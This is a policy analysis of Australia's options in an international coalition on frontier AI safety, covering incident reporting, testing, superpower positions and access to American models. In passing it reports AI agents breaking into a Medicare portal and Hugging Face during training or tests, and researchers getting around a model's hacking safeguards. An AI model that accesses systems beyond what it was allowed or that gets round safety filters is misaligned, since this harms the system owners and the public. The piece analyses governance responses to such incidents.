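Australia's access to information directly from companies depends more on its own law than on membership of international bodies. A developer that sells the same model everywhere can still choose to send incident reports only to the governments that require them. Australia would therefore need its own reporting law even if it joined every international body. Members could share the reports they received with each other, but a non-member couldn't count on seeing them.

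Australia's allies would probably warn it about a serious danger even if it didn't join, since the Five Eyes partners already share intelligence and have little reason to leave an Australian hospital exposed. Joining would also teach Australian staff how to test a model and give them a say in what counts as a failure, which a warning would not. Nobody has measured how much these benefits are worth, but in the example members need to withhold less than a quarter of the total from non-members to make joining worthwhile.

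### Waiting for the science

The Australian Information Industry Association, which represents technology companies, told the Productivity Commission that any new laws should cover only high-risk uses until AI's development was clearer. There is a good argument for waiting, because testers still get different scores from the same model, and a capability threshold that looks sensible now may look wrong in a year. An international rule would be especially slow to correct, because many governments would have to agree on the change.

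In 1980, the British scholar David Collingridge described the difficulty with waiting for certainty before regulating. Early in a technology's life, governments can still change its direction but don't know enough about its effects. By the time they understand the effects, people and businesses depend on the technology, so it is much harder to change and regulation may no longer be practical.

Businesses' own complaints also weaken the case for delay, because these businesses want predictable rules and waiting does not provide them. The same association said that uncertainty about future rules was having a "dampening effect on investment". MYOB, an accounting software company, wanted to know when the proposed guardrails would arrive and who would be legally responsible. The health company Montu feared excessive regulation, but added that having no clear rules "creates risks of its own".

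Governments could start a common agreement with duties that depend less on settled science. A developer can report a break-in or let evaluators test a model before anyone agrees on the right capability threshold. Those reports and tests would also supply evidence for setting the threshold later. The agreement could include a fixed date for review.

### Spending scarce staff at home

Australia has few people who can test advanced AI, and preparing for international meetings takes time they could spend helping Australian regulators. The Productivity Commission wants agencies to urgently finish their searches for legal gaps. The Australian Research Data Commons, a national research data organisation, and DIGI, a technology industry group, told the Commission that regulators needed more resources for AI.

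Recruitment is another concern. Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026) reports that respondents to a Good Ancestors poll of 139 AI safety and policy professionals were excited about the Australian institute but warned that too much red tape could deter the best candidates. Specialists who want to test models would probably dislike spending their time negotiating joint statements.

But writing separate rules takes staff as well. Australia would have to design its own tests, keep them up to date and persuade each developer to cooperate. Joint testing spreads this work across several countries, and what Australian staff learn from it helps regulators at home. The sensible way to save staff time is to leave most summits to diplomats and reserve the institute's specialists for technical work. A joint test of agents would be a better use of the institute's time than another declaration.

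### What Australians want

Most Australians think AI's potential risks to society outweigh its potential benefits. The Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 64% held this view in March 2026, up from 52% in 2024, while 34% thought the benefits were greater. The poll surveyed 2,013 adults, according to The Straits Times' *Australians value China ties over US as Trump confidence slumps* (2026). Xinhua's *Majority of Australians believe AI risks outweigh benefits* (2026) gives the latest figure as 65%.

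The result depends partly on the answers offered. In January 2026 the polling company Talbot Mills asked 2,010 adults a similar question with "unsure" as an option. It found that 46% thought the risks outweighed the benefits, 33% thought the opposite and 21% were unsure. Some of the Lowy Institute's majority may therefore hold their view only weakly.

The January poll also asked which approach Australia should take to regulating AI. The Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) gives the options and results:

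- 36% chose "strict rules that limit risk, even if it slows innovation", up from 28% in August 2025.
- 53% chose a balanced approach, with clear rules to protect people that still allow innovation.
- 5% chose minimal rules, which would leave decisions to the market unless problems arose.

The campaign wants stronger safeguards, and its balanced option let people choose protection and innovation without giving up either. The follow-up question is more informative because people who had chosen balance had to say which way they leaned. With their answers included, 69% supported strict rules and 22% supported minimal ones.

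Strong rules might encourage people to use AI. *Australians back AI rules as trust gap remains wide* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a Tech Policy Design Institute survey of more than 2,300 Australians, in which 70% said they would use AI more if strong rules were in place. People often predict their own behaviour badly, but the result weakens the claim that regulation would necessarily slow adoption.

Support for international rules is much less clear. When the January poll asked who should be "most responsible" for managing AI's risks, 38% chose government, 27% technology companies, 12% the public and only 9% international bodies such as the UN. The other 91% may still support cooperation, since a government can take responsibility by joining an agreement. In 2024 Hammond-Errey cited a finding that 80% of Australians considered managing AI risk a global priority. But the polls suggest that voters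 would more readily accept a common standard if an Australian regulator enforced it and answered to Parliament.

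## Can middle powers succeed without the United States and China?

Middle powers don't need permission from Washington or Beijing to share test results, demand incident reports or set conditions for selling AI in their own countries. They probably cannot stop an American or Chinese company from training a dangerous model. This is a serious limit, because the Medicare and Hugging Face break-ins happened during training or internal tests, before any product went on sale.

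The main objection to a coalition is that the leading developers are in two countries whose governments did not sign the Call for Control, while most of the countries that did sign are those developers' customers. Developers will comply with lenient rules, but little will change, and they can respond to strict rules by no longer selling in those countries and continuing to operate at home. Many analysts expect a global standards body to have little effect without American and Chinese support, according to Reporter.gr, a Greek news site drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting.

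### What the United States rejects

In his speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, Trump argued against global control of AI mainly by citing competition with China. According to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*, he said the United States was ahead "by a lot" and would stay ahead. He also doubted the danger, and Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’* reports that he compared warnings about AI to warnings about global warming. But he promised to watch the technology and to use existing law enforcement powers where necessary.

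Michael Kratsios, his science and technology adviser, told the Security Council the next day that rapid progress was no reason to pause development or "to constrain it with new global governance structures" (dpa-AFX, *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*). He accepted international dialogue as long as it did not drift towards governance.

Kratsios also gave other countries an alternative, saying that Americans' representatives would regulate AI on their behalf and "You should do the same for your people." Taken at face value, this leaves Australia or Canada free to set conditions for any model sold there. Washington might well object once an American company lost sales, but a group of countries enforcing similar laws at home would be harder to attack than a single global regulator.

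### The White House Accord

A week after Trump's speech, he and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the name he now prefers for AI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments. Companies that train and deploy frontier models agree to:

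1. monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that the models do not hack into other systems
2. have an internal team check that these controls work
3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess them
4. give an independent committee of the board the job of overseeing the process and making sure the company fixes any problems.

The first commitment covers training, whereas the Call for Control asks only for testing before deployment. If the accord had been in force in June, OpenAI's agent would have breached it by entering the Medicare portal. But the companies did not promise to tell other governments about incidents, so Australia might have waited just as long to hear about it.

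The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), it leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply. Trump called it "morally binding". Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that he thinks AI companies should police themselves. According to Reuters, the White House in December gave companies until the end of the month to hire auditors and set a deadline of 31 January 2027 for minimum standards for internal controls.

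IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the signatories also accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Public agencies in middle powers could ask to see the auditors' findings before buying a model, without waiting for such rules or creating a new institution.

### What China supports

The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) says China does not oppose international oversight within the UN framework. China already regulates algorithms and training data at home and requires labels on AI-generated content. In 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization.

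At the Security Council in September, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, invited countries to join his government's initiative on global AI governance. He also said technology giants should submit to legal regulation and public oversight. He spent much of his speech attacking the United States, though he did not name it. According to dpa-AFX, he complained that "certain major Powers" were using monopoly to pursue "digital hegemony". He wanted more open-source development, which would suit Chinese companies that publish their models' weights.

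Judging by its record, China looks much more likely to sign a broad UN framework than to let inspectors into a Chinese laboratory. It endorsed the closing statements of the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi summits, none of which gave outsiders access to its developers. It did not sign the Call for Control, which asks companies to give evaluators enough access to judge the risks.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, raised the subject with President Xi Jinping on 17 November 2026. The Canadian government said they agreed to strengthen cooperation on global AI governance. EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026) notes that the government's account included no coordinating body or timetable. The next day, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen, Carney suggested starting with ways to monitor AI and share lessons from incidents. Neither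 would require China to limit its developers, so both are sensible subjects for a first agreement.

### How much of the world economy signed

Twenty countries signed the Call for Control at launch, and the president of the European Commission signed separately. Eight of the twenty belong to the European Union, so adding the whole EU to the list would count them twice, which the estimate below avoids. It uses rounded 2025 figures at market exchange rates, with world output at about US$117 trillion.

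| Group | Output, US$ trillion | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 12 signatories outside the EU | 8 | 7% |
| 8 signatories in the EU | 10 | 8% |
| The other 19 EU countries | 11 | 10% |
| All signatories plus the rest of the EU | 29 | 25% |
| United States | 31 | 26% |
| China | 19 | 17% |

The countries that signed for themselves produce about 15% of world output. Including the rest of the EU raises this to 25%, close to the American share. The higher figure is defensible because the Commission enforces EU rules on frontier models in every member state, but its president's signature does not commit France or Italy to anything. More states have joined since September. If Britain, Japan, South Korea and India also joined, the total would be roughly 37%.

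These percentages overstate the coalition's leverage. A country's share of world output may differ from its share of an AI company's sales, and a customer that depends on a product will hesitate to give it up. Suppose a developer earns US$10 billion a year in profit in the coalition's markets, and obeying the coalition's rules would cost it US$2 billion. The developer would comply if it were certain to be shut out of those markets otherwise.

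But suppose also that the coalition's own businesses would lose US$40 billion a year without the model. The developer may then doubt that governments would exclude the model. If it puts the probability of exclusion at *p*, refusing to comply costs it an average of *p* × US$10 billion. Complying is cheaper only if *p* is above 20%. A larger market makes refusal more expensive, but greater dependence on the model lowers *p*, which can cancel the advantage of size.

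Customers who can switch suppliers depend less on any one of them. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that his company had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents, according to The Indian Express. It chose that model because comparable American tools had more restrictions. Switching can therefore also weaken safety. If a coalition excluded one developer, some of that developer's customers might move to a model with fewer safeguards.

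### Conditions on market access

Macron has already suggested making the principles of the Paris Call a condition of selling AI. The rules are the easier part, because several major developers want similar ones. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked at the Security Council for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, and for fast incident reporting.

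A coalition may have to force only some AI companies to comply, though these include some of the richest. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American standards body modelled on the one that oversees the country's stockbrokers. Developers could voluntarily submit models for evaluation up to 30 days before release. According to Reporter.gr, some Trump administration officials liked the idea, but it stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Elon Musk told Trump they opposed it.

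Market conditions would most likely fail when a government first had to block a popular model. Businesses would complain at once, while the harm the rule prevented might never become visible. Governments could make the threat more believable by blocking only new models, because customers would keep the version they already used and lose only the improvement. In the example above, that might cut their loss from US$40 billion to US$4 billion.

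This creates a security risk, because attackers elsewhere could use the newer model while defenders in the coalition went without it. Members could reduce that risk by exempting their cyber security agencies. Even a well-enforced market rule has less effect on a company's experiments in its home country, or on a model whose weights anyone can download.

### Chip-making machines and other inputs

Chip-making inputs look like stronger leverage. Trager proposes that members withhold chip-making machines and optics from uncertified countries, and the Netherlands and Germany, which supply them, both signed the Call.

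The plan would probably break down when the Dutch government had to refuse an export licence for chipmaking machines. Most of the advanced chips that American developers use come from factories in Taiwan, so a ban meant to restrain those developers would first hit Taiwanese manufacturers. The Dutch machines also contain American components, which the US government could withhold in return. Factories would keep running the machines they already had, so the dispute would hurt the Netherlands long before any developer ran short of chips. The Dutch have little left to withhold from China, because they already block sales of their most advanced machines there.

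The *Pax Silica Declaration*, the founding text of the American coalition on AI supply chains, describes a reliable supply chain as "indispensable to our mutual economic security". A government that signed it would find it awkward to withhold parts from the United States to change American policy. The machines are more useful for getting Washington to listen than as a threat that a government would carry out.

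### Pooled testing

Countries can test released models together without American or Chinese consent, and the Network already does so. In October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed a two-country partnership that goes further in some respects. The St Kitts Nevis Observer (2026) reports that they will work on compatible security standards, regularly discuss frontier capabilities, and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. They can share sensitive information through Five Eyes channels, which also include Australia and the United States.

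Middle powers could most easily lose early access to models. When the Trump administration blocked Britain's institute in 2026, it showed that Washington can keep even a trusted ally away from unreleased models. Pooling staff does not solve this, because ten institutes without access learn no more about an unreleased model than one. They could still test each model on the day of its release and compare results within days. That would be too late to prevent a model from escaping during training, but early enough to warn hospitals and banks.

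### Building a frontier model

A coalition could reduce its dependence by developing advanced AI itself. Yoshua Bengio and researchers from institutes in Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Sweden proposed this in *Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (November 2025). They warn that countries without their own frontier models or the hardware to train them "will have to choose between dependence and weakness". The Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025) summarises their remedy, which is for mid-sized economies to pool computing infrastructure, data and talent.

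Macron made a related argument at the UN, saying that every region should develop its own computing power and language models and be able to independently examine the systems it uses (Xinhua, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). Kratsios thinks complete self-sufficiency is unrealistic for any country. In Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*, he defines AI sovereignty as owning and using the best technology available, and offers American help with it. Accepting that help would not reduce a country's dependence on American technology.

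By the Blueprint's figures, a coalition of every country except the United States and China would have about 10% of the world's computing capacity, two-thirds of China's share. A company can train a leading model with less than 10%, so the coalition might have enough, but businesses and universities already use much of this capacity.

The project would most likely fail at pooling resources. Governments would have to give up scarce chips and researchers to a data centre in another country, agree on who controlled the model, and pay again for each new generation. They would probably also have to buy the chips from an American company. A smaller success might still be useful, because countries with a model slightly behind the frontier would lose less by excluding a better one.

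The safety argument is less clear. A public project would give governments staff with first-hand experience of frontier training, which inspectors badly need, but it would also add a competitor to a race that many of the project's supporters think is already too fast. A coalition that built a model would have to accept at least the controls it demanded of others, including during training.

### Brokering between the superpowers

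Guterres wants the United States and China to talk as the United States and the Soviet Union did during the Cold War. A middle power on good terms with both could arrange meetings, draft text or suggest compromises. Carney's talks with Xi are an example of the first step.

But the United States and China can also talk directly. Before Trump met Xi in September, officials were discussing a communication channel for AI concerns. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a review by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, refers to "a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents" that week. Middle powers have no obvious role in such a deal.

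A middle power that tries to broker between the United States and China will probably fail if neither asks for a broker, but they may find technical help easier to accept. Bengio told the Security Council that countries need a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report it. If scientists from several countries had already written the definition, the superpowers could use it in their own channel without conceding anything to each other. The middle powers would in turn need a promise that they would receive warnings too.

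### Preparing rules for later

American policy could change. The US government halted the release of an Anthropic model in June 2026, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*, so it will intervene when it sees a reason to. The White House Accord leaves room for legislation, and the support inside the administration for Hassabis's proposal suggests that Trump's officials disagree.

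Schwab and colleagues cite a Chatham House argument that meaningful global coordination will become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only if governments can build on existing institutions. The incidents of 2026 crossed borders, but they were evidently not serious enough to change Trump's mind. If a worse incident changed it, governments would have little time to negotiate, and rules that several countries had already tried would have an advantage. Schwab and colleagues also describe a slower route that practitioners expect, in which voluntary commitments become shared assessments and then market expectations that work much like regulation.

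It is uncertain whether the United States would adopt a coalition's rules. In a crisis, Congress might prefer to write its own and expect everyone else to follow them. A coalition can improve its chances by using terms American companies already accept. It could reasonably start with the accord's internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, and add incident reports to other governments.

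### Two plans to stop superintelligence

Some researchers want a coalition to do much more than test models. In *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Alex Amadori and colleagues argue that middle powers could start such a coalition without either superpower. Members would give up pursuing superintelligence and use their combined trade to press other countries to do the same. The pressure would increase as more countries joined.

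The plan would let middle powers act without waiting for permission, but it relies largely on trade pressure. A superpower that expected superintelligence to give it a decisive military and economic advantage might accept heavy losses to get there first. The pressure would hurt members too, and some would be tempted to leave. The launch signatories of the Call account for at most about a quarter of world output, far too little to apply this kind of pressure even if they wanted to.

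Scher and colleagues instead begin with the draft agreement led by Washington and Beijing. They estimate that an American pause alone would gain only around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, another developer would probably reach the same point within a couple of years. In their view, only a coalition that includes both superpowers has the influence to bring in nearly everyone else, through security guarantees, access to AI infrastructure or, if necessary, sanctions.

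By their reasoning, middle powers also have a role. A deal between the superpowers would eventually need other countries to track chips, control exports and refuse to host developers that wanted to escape the limits. Countries that had already written reporting laws and trained inspectors could do this sooner, and in return could ask for a say in the rules, which the draft doesn't guarantee them.

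Neither plan is close to adoption. Amadori and colleagues' plan requires many countries to accept economic harm before the United States and China act. Scher and colleagues' plan depends on those two rivals agreeing to something that one of them has just publicly rejected.

### Anton Leicht's critique

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI and middle powers, thinks people working on AI governance have misjudged what these countries can achieve. He made his case, which Schwab and colleagues summarise, before the Call for Control. The EU's AI Act was the leading attempt to govern frontier developers from outside, and he thinks it has faltered. Its implementation has been delayed repeatedly, and enforcing it against American companies is politically risky. The EU could shape technology abroad when its rules attracted little political attention, but AI now attracts a great deal.

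Leicht also argues that no international agreement can bind an American government that regards control over its own AI industry as a strategic necessity. Countries without a frontier developer absorb the disruption AI causes and capture few of the gains. He thinks using their domestic laws to constrain frontier development has become counterproductive, and that reflexively pursuing sovereignty could leave them on a "permanent periphery". He wants them to concentrate on governing how people and businesses deploy AI.

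Much of Leicht's account fits the evidence. Trump's and Kratsios's speeches confirm what he says about Washington, and a country like Australia has its clearest legal power over deployment. His account is less persuasive as a reason to leave developers alone. The agent in the Medicare portal had no Australian deployer, so rules on deployment would not have covered it.

Hardly anyone has tried the strategy he criticises. Of the middle powers Schwab and colleagues mapped, only the EU legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. That one troubled law is limited evidence about what a group of countries could do with a few narrow duties. A duty to report incidents is much less likely to provoke a confrontation than a ban on training, and OpenAI and Anthropic have told Australia's parliament they would welcome one.

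### Canada's and Britain's bids to lead

Canada has been the more active recruiter. In a speech at Davos in early 2026, Carney called on middle powers to work together. According to Reporter.gr, when Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, approached him about the joint effort on AI that September, Carney replied by text within ten minutes, "Of course. We're in." Three days before the Call's launch, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, convened like-minded ministers to discuss AI safety. Speaking later at Chatham House, Solomon called for coalitions that would build secure, democratic technology as well as govern it.

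People who want Canada to lead know its limits. At a private discussion that BetaKit attended at the British High Commission in Ottawa in June, one policy adviser said that "nothing would happen" if Carney demanded a pause in AI development, and saw this as a reason to build a coalition. Another participant had heard from staff at frontier companies who did not trust the American government to act in good faith and wanted middle powers to step in. But at the G7 summit that week, Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead an AI coalition.

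Britain has the better technical claim, because its AI Security Institute is the strongest government tester. Its diplomatic position is less settled, because it did not sign the Call for Control but Burnham has promised to lead work on a global AI agreement. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that Britain should help middle powers coordinate and take a leading role on AI security. The government is also considering a legal duty to report serious AI incidents, which would give it an example to offer other countries.

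Britain's best opportunity is its 2027 G20 presidency, which it plans to use to pursue shared principles and standards for AI. The United States, China and Australia are all members, so Britain can reach governments that Canada's coalition has not. But the G20 works by consensus, so the United States can block any text that resembles global governance. Britain will probably fail if it starts by proposing a new regulator. A common definition of a serious incident is a more realistic goal, because Kratsios accepts the exchange of best practices and the two superpowers have already begun to deal with each other on incidents.

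## Would joining endanger Australia's access to American AI?

Australia has not visibly lost any access to American AI by signing the Call for Control. The United States cut off foreign users in June 2026, but that was three months before the Call, and the order covered allies and rivals alike. Retaliation is more likely if Australia enforces rules that cost American companies money, whether those rules are its own or shared with other countries.

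### What Australia runs on

Most Australian users reach a frontier model over the internet, on terms that an American company sets. The developer or a cloud provider keeps the weights, so it can raise the price, narrow the permitted uses or drop a customer. *Sovereignty through managed dependence* (Merchant, 2026), a report for the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, gives examples from government and business:

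- GovAI, the AI platform for government agencies, runs on cloud services from Amazon and Microsoft.
- Amazon will operate a A$2 billion cloud for Top Secret material from 2027, and Australia has no alternative at that classification.
- OpenAI has a A$7 billion partnership with the Australian data-centre company NEXTDC. The building is Australian, but the models run on Microsoft's systems.

Keeping data in Australia therefore solves only part of the problem. Officials can mark a document for Australian eyes only, but the Lowy Institute's *Why “Australian AIs only” is harder than it sounds* points out that this does not determine who controls an AI capability built from the document.

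An agency can also hold its own copy of a model, by downloading published weights or by having a developer install a closed model on a classified system. The copy would keep working after a cut-off but fall behind as newer models came out. Merchant rules out Chinese models for sensitive work on security grounds, which leaves only the United States as a supplier.

### Why a home-grown rival is unlikely

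The most detailed Australian proposal would spend A$4.5 billion to A$5 billion over five years on government-owned "AI factories". Merchant compares this with an estimate of about US$500 billion for frontier development. That estimate is far higher than the hundreds of millions that Bengio and colleagues give as the cost of a single leading system, and it presumably includes the data centres and later models a country would need to keep up. France and Canada have backed their national developers, Mistral and Cohere, but Merchant finds that both are still falling further behind.

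Australia is also short of AI workers. Jisoo Kim and Aaron Brown, writing for the Perth USAsia Centre in August 2026, cite an industry estimate that Australia had 33,600 in 2023, about a sixth of what the sector may need by 2030. They suggest that Australia, Britain and Canada build an open model together as a backup, but accept that this would take a great deal of money and perhaps a decade.

Merchant sees little use for a model that lags behind the frontier. She argues that it could not replace the best models if Australia lost access to them, and that importing is cheaper while access lasts. This overstates the case, because an agency that lost its main model would much rather have an older one than none, and plenty of office work does not need the newest. But the agency can cheaply keep copies of published models as a backup, without training its own.

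### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and the company gave it only to a small group of organisations for cyber defence. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from both, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign staff, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it turned both off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

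The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got around Fable's safeguards and had it identify software weaknesses. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that many less capable models could find the same weaknesses. Anthropic added a filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned worldwide the next day. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

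In early June Anthropic extended an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to organisations in 15 more countries, including the Australian Signals Directorate and some Australian companies. Information Age's *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia's cyber defenders* reports that the model had by then found more than 10,000 serious security flaws. Information Age's *Australia loses access to Anthropic’s most advanced AI* reports that Australia's agencies lost Mythos within about two weeks of getting it. The reason is unclear, because the order named Mythos 5 and not the preview. Anthropic may have applied the order broadly to be safe.

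The end of the controls did not restore Australia's access to Mythos. Some American organisations were allowed to use Mythos 5 again from 26 June, but Australian agencies still had no access to Mythos on 2 July, Information Age's *Australia regains Anthropic's Fable AI* reports. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, also reserved the right to bring the controls back. OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal on 19 June, during the ban. There is no sign that anyone would have used Mythos to check that old statistics website for weaknesses, but Australia's cyber defenders had just lost a tool for finding them.

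Washington can also restrict access without a formal order. In late June OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to. In September the White House likewise only requested the block on Britain's AI Security Institute. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, although the institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Australia's memorandum with Britain would not have helped, since the British testers did not have Mythos 5.1 either.

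Australia would have faced these restrictions even if it had signed nothing. The June order came before the Call and covered every foreign country. Britain did not sign the Call, but that did not protect its access in September. In both cases the Americans gave security reasons for limiting a powerful model.

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *US export control on Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that allies must now treat AI dependence as a strategic risk. It adds that G7 leaders discussed giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. Australia is not a G7 member, so it would have to ask for a place in any such scheme.

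### Managed dependence

Merchant argues that Australia should accept the dependence and negotiate better terms. She wants it to secure models as capable as those available inside the United States, and enough American-run computing in Australia for sensitive work. She proposes three sets of negotiations.

1. With the US government, Australia would finish the Technology Prosperity Deal that the two countries agreed to develop in October 2025. The text would name access to frontier AI as a priority and exempt Australia from export controls on models.
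2. With Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, it would sign memorandums that promise prompt access to new releases, including on classified systems, and fair treatment for Australian businesses. Australia already has a memorandum with Anthropic, but it mainly covers safety research and economic data.
3. With cloud companies, it would trade planning approvals and grid connections for commitments on capacity, continuity and price.

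She argues that Australia should become so useful to the United States that cutting it off would harm American interests. She compares this with AUKUS, the defence pact between Australia, Britain and the United States, under which Australia gets advanced American military technology. She opposes threatening to withhold Australia's assets, because a close ally's assets are valuable when the Americans trust it, and a threat would destroy that trust.

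Britain's experience is the main reason for doubt. Britain had a technology deal with Washington, memorandums with all three developers and decades of intelligence cooperation, but the White House still asked companies to hold models back. Merchant notes that the Americans had tied Britain's deal to unrelated trade disputes, which allowed them to suspend it. She wants Australia's deal to stand alone. That would help, but the deal still wouldn't be enforceable in court.

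Promises from developers are even weaker, because a company has to obey its own government. Equal treatment with Americans might have brought Mythos back sooner, but it would not have kept Fable running in June, since Americans lost it too.

Merchant also wants the AI Safety Institute to concentrate on national security tests and lead joint work among the Five Eyes countries. That would make good use of a small budget and the Signals Directorate's skills. But in November the government gave the institute the much wider job of supporting a regulator for all frontier developers, and a narrow focus on security would leave part of that job undone.

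Her plan doesn't require Australia to leave the Call for Control, but the two would conflict later. A government whose main aim was to keep its access would hesitate to fine an American developer or block a model, and common rules depend on governments being willing to do both.

### A regional alternative

In RAND's *Bilateral AI Partnerships Alone Won't Secure Australia. Here’s a Multilateral Alternative* (2026), Vanessa Geidel, an analyst at RAND Australia, focuses on different problems, namely cyberattacks, fraud, disinformation and the monitoring of shipping, all of which cross borders in Asia and the Pacific. She finds that most of Australia's practical AI projects with other countries are bilateral, while its multilateral work is mainly about norms.

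She proposes federated learning, a way to train one AI model on data held in several places. Suppose Australia, Singapore and Japan want to detect a new kind of bank fraud. Each country trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the changes in the model's settings to a coordinator. The coordinator combines the changes and returns an improved model, and the cycle repeats. Each country gets a detector trained on all three countries' cases without handing over its customer records.

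Geidel argues that the region is well placed to do this. Singapore is strong in AI governance, Japan has a lot of computing power, Taiwan makes chips and South Korea has major AI companies. Australia could contribute data on shipping and disinformation in the Pacific, which would indirectly help island states that cannot yet take part. An early start could also make Australia a preferred partner in the region.

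Her main example is a fraud detector at Taiwan's Fubon Financial Holdings, which caught 80% of fraud and kept NT$360 million from criminals. It shows that the method can work inside one country's financial sector, but governments sharing security data would face harder problems. Researchers have shown that the changes a member sends can sometimes reveal the data behind them, and a hacked member could corrupt the shared model. The countries would also have to agree on who runs the coordinator.

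More importantly, federated learning would not replace Mythos or GPT-6 if Australia lost access to them, because a shared fraud detector is a specialised tool. Geidel is right that bilateral deals cannot pool regional data, but pooling it does not address access to American AI. Australia could pursue her proposal alongside Merchant's plan, since the two need different staff and partners.

### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

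Australia signed the Pax Silica Declaration on 12 December 2025 with the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and Israel. De la Cruz reports in *Australia Joins Global Pact to Secure Critical Minerals Supply Chains* that the government said it wanted a safe and inclusive digital economy and a more resilient region. American aims are more competitive. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who leads the initiative, told the Hudson Institute that the United States must make sure "American-led systems are the global default".

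Pax Silica has grown quickly. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists Finland and Norway as members, so the two countries that launched the Call for Control were already in the US-led coalition. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan. He notes criticism that the initiative is unfocused, centred on the United States and not binding, but still thinks highly of its potential.

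On 15 November 2026 ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the text. The members call economic security fundamental to national security. They want to protect sensitive technology, including the software, materials and knowledge behind AI, and critical infrastructure, such as ports, energy supplies and data networks. They also want to rely less on any one supplier.

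The State Department announced five proposed working groups:

- policies that favour innovation
- the use of AI in important industries
- cooperation across the AI supply chain
- safe harbours and hubs for supply-chain security
- the security and resilience of AI.

The declaration aims to keep AI technology away from hostile states and supplies moving. It does not mention testing models before release, reporting incidents or preventing loss of control. The last working group could take up some of these issues, since containing a model during training is partly a security problem.

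Australia signed this declaration eight weeks after the Call for Control. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates also signed both. Helberg expected Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Commission to sign a week later, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). At least three of those four had signed the Call. Washington evidently did not require its partners to reject the Call.

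### Five Eyes and AUKUS

In June 2026 the Five Eyes partners jointly urged organisations to act on the fast-changing cyber risks from AI, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer. Canada has since signed the Call, and its renewed partnership with Britain still provides for sensitive reports to be sent through Five Eyes channels. This is encouraging for Australia, though it shows Britain's attitude to Canada rather than Washington's.

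AUKUS is best known for nuclear-powered submarines but also covers AI and other advanced technologies. Under the pact, the United States certified Australia's export controls as comparable to its own, so much defence trade between them needs no licence. Merchant would extend this arrangement to frontier models. The pact did not help Australia in June, because the order made no exception for AUKUS partners.

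### Where the commitments could collide

All these arrangements are meant to make AI secure, but against different threats. The American-led ones mainly guard against theft, hostile states and broken supply chains. The Call also covers harm that the model or its developer might cause.

| Arrangement | Main aim | Possible friction with the Call |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration | Protect AI supply chains and technology | The group on innovation could favour lighter rules than mandatory testing |
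| Five Eyes | Share intelligence and defend against cyberattacks | Australia could not pass secret reports to most other signatories |
| AUKUS | Develop and share defence technology | Export controls could limit what foreign evaluators see |

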